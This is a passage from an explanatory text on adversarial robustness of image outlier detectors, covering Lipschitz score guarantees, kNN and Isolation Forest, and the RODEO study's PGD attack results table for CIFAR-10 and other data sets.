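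The radii are also too small to cover the usual budget for attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. That budget, 8/255 per pixel, allows an $L_2$ change of up to 0.88 on MNIST and 1.74 on CIFAR-10, whereas an $L_2$ radius of 72/255 is about 0.28.

The kNN detector, a classical method, offers the same guarantee without any training. If an image moves by $\epsilon$, its distance to every image the detector was fitted on changes by at most $\epsilon$, and so does its distance to the $k$-th nearest one. That last distance is the kNN score, so the score is 1-Lipschitz. Isolation Forest's score is not, because it can jump when an image crosses a cut, even if the image moves very little.

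This kind of guarantee is of limited use for detecting adversarial images. It protects a detector meant to find different objects, such as an 8 among 6s. To catch an adversarial image, the detector has to respond to the small change itself, but neither a 1-Lipschitz score nor pixel distance can rise by more than the length of that change.

### When the detector itself is the target

Attacks can easily change the scores of ordinary outlier detectors. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors fitted on one class of images, with images of other classes as the outliers. This task differs from detecting adversarial images because there is no separate classifier to fool. The attacker alters the detector's inputs so that outliers look normal to it and normal images look like outliers.

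They used PGD with 1,000 steps and a budget of 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones. The table gives AUROCs in percent before and after the attack, for CIFAR-10 and as an average over 11 data sets. OCSDF is the 1-Lipschitz detector by Béthune and colleagues:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Average, clean | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore (pretrained features) | 68.3 | 0.0 | 80.2 | 2.3 |
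| MSAD (pretrained features) | 97.2 | 0.0 | 88.6 | 0.8 |
| CSI (self-supervised training) | 94.3 | 2.7 | 84.2 | 1.0 |
| APAE (autoencoder) | 55.2 | 0.0 | 63.0 | 9.5 |
| OCSDF | 57.1 | 22.9 | 64.3 | 23.7 |
| RODEO | 87.4 | 70.2 | 83.7 | 63.5 |

MSAD had the best result in the table on clean images but the worst average under attack, so high accuracy on clean images offered no protection. Standard benchmarks for out-of-distribution detectors would not reveal this because they leave out attacks.

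RODEO, Mirzaei and colleagues' own detector, uses an image generator to turn normal images into similar-looking outliers, then trains a network to separate the two groups while both are under attack. Much of its robustness, like the verifier's, comes from adversarial training, but the choice of training outliers matters too. When Mirzaei and colleagues replaced the generated outliers with random noise but kept the adversarial training, the AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.2 to 15.2.

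The test is harsher than many real attacks because it alters the normal images as well as the outliers. Someone trying to get just a single image past a detector can't control the clean images it is compared with. The comparison also leaves out LOF, Isolation Forest and the one-class SVM, so it doesn't show whether the classical detectors' performance would drop as much.
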